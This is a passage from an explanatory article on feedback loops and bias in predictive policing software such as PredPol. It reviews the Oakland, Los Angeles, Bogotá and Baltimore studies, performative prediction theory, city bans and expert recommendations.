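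Liu and colleagues cite Ensign's urn paper but call it "rather different" from their own model, which covers a single round of decisions. Their model doesn't include retraining on the results, so it has no feedback loop in Lum's sense.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) focuses on repeated retraining. Its example is a speech recogniser that makes more errors for people with a minority accent. Some of these people stop using it, so the next version has less of their speech to learn from and makes even more errors for them. Unlike Lum's loop, which adds records about the neighbourhoods it harms, this one reduces the data about the harmed group.

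The process needs no bias at the start, as a simulation with two groups of equal size showed. The model initially served both groups about equally well, but random fluctuations left one with slightly fewer users, and the model began to favour the other. In most runs, accuracy for the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues then trained the model to give more weight to examples with large errors, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. Accuracy stayed at about 80 percent.

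They also tested this method on an autocomplete system, using tweets in African American English and Standard American English. Among people typing the African American English tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system rose from 70 to 85 percent. They simulated the long-term effect from these survey answers. The paper reports a parallel finding but cites neither Lum nor Ensign, so it is not evidence of their influence.

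### Models that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general theory of models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory treats the data as a function of the model in use, written D(θ) for a model with parameters θ.

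One of their examples shows the effect of retraining. Suppose 70 percent of a group would default if the bank made no predictions, and predicting a default rate above 50 percent raises the actual rate by one fifth of the excess. If the bank predicts 70 percent, 74 percent default. If it retrains and predicts 74 percent, 74.8 percent default. With further retraining, the rate settles at 75 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the data doesn't respond too strongly to changes in the model and the measure of error is sufficiently well behaved, but it may never settle if either condition fails.

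A stable model can still be undesirable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data gives no reason to change them. When patrols follow the records, the 60:40 split between two districts with equal crime persists, so it is stable in this sense but still wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate predictions are always achievable, no matter how predictions influence the data, but are often undesirable.

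Perdomo and colleagues cite Ensign as well as Lum and Isaac, but they describe patrols as deterring crime, so a forecast of high crime tends to make itself false. Lum argues that the forecast appears to come true because patrols uncover crime. Perdomo's basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whereas in Ensign's urn the result can depend on which records came first.

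Later research has grouped several of these problems under the term "performative prediction". *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) treats the delayed impact of lending rules as a case of it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they bring about. This aim is not enough for policing, because a model can predict police records well while misrepresenting crime. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the broader claim that predictions are performative whenever they concern people.

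Hardt and Mendler-Dünner extend the idea to models trained on text or images that earlier models generated. They cite Ensign's urn paper when discussing fairness concerns about data feedback loops, and describe another possible result, "model collapse", in which a model loses important parts of the original data. They also describe Bertrand and colleagues' proof that retraining generative models on their own output converges if the share of generated data is small enough. Fresh human data serves much like residents' reports in policing, because it doesn't depend on the previous model.

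### Lum's later research

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue that standard definitions of fairness do not work for general-purpose language models, which serve too many groups and purposes at once. They discuss feedback only briefly, warning that repeated interaction with a model could amplify small biases and that training new systems on generated content could reduce the quality of what people find online. They say the first effect still needs empirical research, and they do not cite the Oakland study.

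In 2025 Lum, by then at Google DeepMind, gave a keynote at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In her abstract, she argues that the dominant ways of evaluating AI fail to capture its most serious effects on people, and she calls for more realistic tests. This concern is closer to her first claim about police data than to feedback loops, which the abstract does not mention. In both cases, a convenient measurement may miss what it is supposed to measure.

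### Police misconduct, city bans and budgets

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), legal researchers Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford identified 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In Chicago, data from the period of misconduct went directly into the city's predictive system. The researchers judged the risk of this extremely high in New Orleans, but secrecy kept them from properly assessing it in Maricopa County, Arizona. The study supports Lum's first claim without relying on a map of drug use. It did not measure how much the misconduct changed any forecast, or whether forecasts made the records worse.

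Cities gave different reasons for abandoning the software. Oakland's police had already dropped their PredPol purchase, amid concern about relations with residents, when the city council banned predictive policing in January 2021. The ban was therefore a precaution and doesn't show how well the software worked.

Santa Cruz, California, was one of PredPol's first customers in 2011. Its police chief suspended the program in 2017, and in June 2020 the city became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing, mainly over concerns about racial bias and civil liberties. The ordinance allows the council to approve a system if peer-reviewed research shows that it will not perpetuate bias, but independent evidence of this kind has been hard to obtain for property crime.

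In Los Angeles, activists had long argued that PredPol reinforced biased policing. In 2019, the police department's inspector general reviewed the software and could not determine from the available data whether it reduced crime. But when the department stopped using PredPol in April 2020, Chief Michel Moore cited the financial pressure of the pandemic. The decision is therefore weak evidence that the department accepted Lum's argument or concluded that the software did not work.

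PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, when SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took on its engineers and some of its technology. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban covers some person-based systems but not forecasts of where crime will occur, which Lum's Oakland study examined.

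## Tests in Los Angeles, Bogotá, Baltimore and other cities

Lum and Isaac's Oakland study used real crime records but did not involve actual patrols. Other researchers have compared arrests in a field trial in Los Angeles, run simulations of crime and policing in Bogotá and Baltimore, and analysed PredPol's forecasts for dozens of police departments. None of these studies combined real patrols, an independent measure of crime and enough time for a loop to develop, so each tested only part of Lum's argument.

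### Arrests in Los Angeles

Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map of 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map showed boxes picked by PredPol's algorithm or by a crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham and colleagues later compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, had co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result.

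The racial makeup of arrests hardly differed between analyst days and algorithm days. In the Foothill division, for example, officers arrested 117 Black, 700 Latino and 199 white people on analyst days, and 118, 756 and 218 on algorithm days. Across the three divisions the p-value was 0.70, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70 percent of the time.

These figures cover every arrest in each division, but only about 3 percent of arrests on analyst days and 6 percent on algorithm days took place in the boxes. Even a strong racial effect inside the boxes would barely have changed the totals. The racial make-up of arrests inside the boxes, a more informative comparison, also did not differ significantly between analyst and algorithm days (p = 0.40), but the numbers were small. In Foothill's boxes, officers arrested two Black people on analyst days and nine on algorithm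 days.

Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, which can mean more arrests of Black people even if the racial mix stays the same. Officers arrested 82 Black people and 20 white people in the analysts' boxes, and 182 Black people and 32 white people in the algorithm's. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise significantly, but an increase of this size would be hard to detect among more than 5,000 arrests.

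Brantingham and colleagues attributed the increase to the algorithm's ability to find places with more crime. To check, they divided arrests in the boxes by the crimes recorded there. The algorithm's figures for North Hollywood are adjusted because it had fewer days there than the analysts.

| Division | Boxes chosen by | Recorded crimes | Arrests | Arrests per 100 crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 221 | 33 | 14.9 |
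| Foothill | Algorithm | 714 | 61 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 485 | 34 | 7.0 |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 1,021 | 57 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | Analyst | 993 | 102 | 10.3 |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 1,937 | 208 | 10.7 |

Arrests per crime were significantly lower in Foothill and did not change significantly in the other two divisions. However, this calculation assumes that recorded crime is the true amount, which Lum disputes. If the records overstated crime in a neighbourhood, the algorithm would pick more boxes there and officers would make more arrests, but arrests per recorded crime could look normal.

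The trial therefore tests whether the software led to more racially skewed arrests than human analysts did, not whether the forecasts reproduced a bias in the records. The analysts' maps may have been biased too. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Los Angeles police make about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and only 1.6 percent are arrests.

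The trial also could not show bias growing, because the two kinds of map alternated within the same division, and whatever officers recorded on an algorithm day became part of the crime history used to make both. To detect a loop, researchers would have to give some divisions the algorithm for many months, keep it from others, and compare how their records changed.

The strength of any loop depends on how much patrols add to the records, and one trial suggests that they can add very little. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh in which officers made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots. Serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in chronic ones. Effects like these would make a loop correct itself.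 But officers can record offences without arresting anyone, and a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that predictive policing reduced crime.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Most crimes enter the records because members of the public report them. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses account for about 80 percent of reports and police on the scene for about 6 percent. This limits feedback, but it doesn't make the records accurate. Lum and Isaac wrote in 2016, in a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that a major source of bias might be "community-driven rather than police-driven".

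Akpinar and colleagues tested this possibility by simulating crime in Bogotá, Colombia. They chose the city because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and publishes the results for each of 19 districts. In the first half of 2014, between 5 and 18 percent of residents were victims of crime, depending on the district, and between 13 and 33 percent of victims told the police.

The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random to match its reporting rate. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining crimes. On each of the next 189 days, the model picked the 50 one-kilometre grid squares with the highest predicted crime. They repeated the process 50 times with new artificial crimes.

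A model trained on every crime, reported or not, picked about the right number of hot spots in each district. The model trained on reports picked 20 percent as many as it should have in Usaquén, where victims reported 13 percent of crimes. In Kennedy, where they reported 28 percent, it picked 126 percent as many. The results differ because a cell in Usaquén needs more than twice as much crime as a cell in Kennedy to generate the same number of reports.

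This is good evidence for a version of Lum's first claim in which residents' behaviour causes the bias and police discretion plays no part. The test conditions also favoured the software, because the model had nearly the same form as the process that generated the crimes. The simulation did not test the second claim, since it had no patrols to discover or deter crime.

The bias didn't track district wealth. Usaquén, which had the lowest reporting rate, is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a below-average rate of 17 percent. The direction of the bias may differ elsewhere. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults when both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings. If that pattern held within a city, reports would overstate assaults in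 Black neighbourhoods relative to others.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for under-reporting by dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. The model then picked roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts but often chose the wrong cells. The adjustment multiplies every cell in a district by the same factor, so it can't account for differences in under-reporting between cells. Correcting for those differences would take a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas. Ordinary surveys also record where victims live, which may not be where the crimes occurred.

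*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a more modest check that needs only crime records. It compares each area's reporting profile with those of areas that have similar crime patterns, and flags the areas that differ. The paper warns that these differences do not estimate missing crime. The check could miss a bias that similar areas share.

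### Whether the data or the model is to blame

Akpinar and colleagues found much the same errors when they replaced the earthquake-style model with a simple moving average of past crimes, which suggests that the data caused the errors. Chapman and colleagues blamed the model instead. Over 48 simulated days, clearer hot spots formed from random crimes, from mostly random crimes with two hot spots added, and from real records from Kent. But the decision to patrol only the top-ranked areas, rather than the model, may have produced those hot spots.

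The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different claims. Akpinar's team left out patrols and measured how unequal records distort a forecast. Chapman's team showed that patrols can distort initially unbiased records. A city could have both problems and would need to fix them separately.

### PredPol's real forecasts

In 2021 the news site The Markup published the first independent analysis of PredPol's actual forecasts in cities across the United States. Gizmodo had found the forecasts on a cloud server with no password. The analysis covered 5.9 million predictions made for 38 cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021. It compared them with census data for block groups, which are areas of about 600 to 3,000 people.

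In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the block groups with the most predictions had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, low-income households were over-represented in those block groups. In 28, the block groups with the fewest predictions had a higher proportion of white residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. Across all block groups, the relationship between predictions and race was fairly weak, with a median correlation of 0.16 for the Black share of the population and −0.26 for the white share.

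The Oakland study had led people to expect this pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't prove bias. Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, replied that areas received more predictions because their residents "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". The Markup had no measure of true crime and could not check whether the predicted crimes later appeared in police records, so it showed who would have experienced the extra patrols but not whether crime justified them. A higher reporting rate doesn't prove that it did, because the Bogotá simulation shows that the rate can reflect residents' willingness to call the police.

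MacDonald also called the data erroneous, saying that police in Jacksonville, Texas, had mistakenly set up duplicate shifts and that files for at least 20 departments contained test reports from after those departments had stopped using the software. The Markup kept the Jacksonville predictions because the department had received them. It removed all predictions from outside the periods in which it had confirmed that a department used the software. Lum and Isaac were among the experts who reviewed a draft of its methods.

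The files also contained nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey, which weakens one objection to the Oakland study, that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. MacDonald said the company advised departments against including such offences but left the decision to them.

Research by one of PredPol's founders is consistent with The Markup's analysis. In 2018 he and his colleagues estimated that if Indianapolis had used the software, Latino residents would have been patrolled two to four times as much as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the predictions less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that PredPol did not adopt it because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

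On Lum's second claim, The Markup found little sign of a loop. In 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. Many officers may have ignored the forecasts. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, which may be incomplete, show that police responded to fewer than 2 percent of them. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, never passed the predictions on to individual officers. Most departments also refused to release their data, and arrests are only some of the incidents that officers record. The results therefore do not rule out a loop in places where officers followed the software closely.

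### Growing bias in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues looked for a feedback loop by simulating 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting in January 2019. They compared PredPol with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with many recent crimes, using either one month or about a year of records for the hot-spot method. They ran each method 20 times in eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and the chance that residents would report each crime (zero or 40 percent).

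Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime there, so two officers together would detect 75 percent. The next day's forecast used only records from before the simulation and crimes that officers had detected or residents had reported. Real patrols probably detect a far smaller share of crimes, which suggests that the simulation exaggerates feedback.

On average over the 300 days, PredPol led to the most detected crime in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest gap in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. By the final day, however, hot-spot policing with the longer history was the most accurate in six settings.

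The table gives the number of settings, out of eight, in which each kind of bias grew over time.

| Type of bias | PredPol | Hot spots, one month | Hot spots, longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality among all neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Bias also grew faster with PredPol than with hot-spot policing on most measures, except the racial gap in police share, which changed fastest under the one-month method in five settings. PredPol may therefore start out fairer and end up less fair, but 300 days was too short to tell.

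A shrinking racial gap was not always a good sign. It meant patrols were shifting from the group of neighbourhoods that started with more police to the other group. If the shift continued, the gap would close and then reverse.

When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, and areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton received more police than their share of crime warranted. Which groups in a city a feedback loop favours or burdens can therefore depend on which crimes a department chooses to forecast.

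These results support Lum's second claim, at least if patrols find as much crime as Semsar and colleagues assumed and deter none. The simulation cannot test her first claim, because it treated Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. If the real records overstated crime in Black neighbourhoods, a method that sent too many officers there could still count as fair. The comparison also implies that cities that abandon predictive software and return to traditional hot-spot maps would still risk a loop.

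Research in Chicago is another reason not to assume that the bias always runs in the direction Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) describes a forecasting model that Rotaru and colleagues built in 2022, partly to study police behaviour. When crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose too, but in poorer areas arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. Rotaru and colleagues concluded that overstretched police were giving priority to wealthy neighbourhoods. If so, arrest data would understate crime in poor neighbourhoods. But their crime data also came from police records, and they acknowledged that no statistical adjustment could reliably remove the bias in those records.

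### Experts' advice

Researchers, lawyers and former police officials discussed this evidence at a June 2024 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025). Ferguson had criticised the use of the Oakland study six years earlier, but he now recommended a safeguard against the loop it described. He argued that place-based systems should exclude crimes that police discover themselves, along with public disorder and other quality-of-life offences. In his workshop slides, *Place-Based Predictive Policing*, he added that departments should not adopt a system until real-world tests had shown that its predictions were reliable for the crimes and places involved.

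Excluding discovered crimes makes sense because Ensign and colleagues found, using an urn model, that discovered incidents drive the feedback. It would not fix the errors in the Bogotá simulation, where the model already used only victims' reports. A department that excluded discovered crimes would also have to stop forecasting drug crime, because residents report so little of it.

Richardson described a broader loop that this safeguard would leave in place. Segregation concentrates social problems in poorer, non-white neighbourhoods, which attracts more police. In her view, the added police presence deepens the disadvantage and reinforces segregation. She cited The Markup's findings as evidence, but those show only where the software forecast crime, not whether the forecasts made neighbourhoods poorer or more segregated.

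Other speakers focused on how cities use forecasts. Renée Cummings, a data ethicist, said the risk is low if a prediction leads to better lighting or a cleaner park, and high if it leads to harassment or unconstitutional searches. In Newark, New Jersey, residents used risk maps to discuss why gun violence clustered around corner shops. The project installed lighting, and certain violent crimes then fell, though the proceedings do not describe a controlled test. Street lights do not add incidents to police records, so this response would avoid Lum's feedback loop even if the original map were biased.

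Several participants wanted an independent body to test policing software before departments use it, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews new medicines. The economist Jens Ludwig said that rejecting data-driven policing entirely would waste an opportunity, and the law professor Elizabeth Joh said that any system should be judged against the alternatives, including officers' own discretion. But a testing body would face the same problem as all these studies. As the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles pointed out in the National Academies proceedings, arrest data includes wrongful arrests and omits every crime that did not lead to an arrest, so it cannot show whether a prediction of crime was right.
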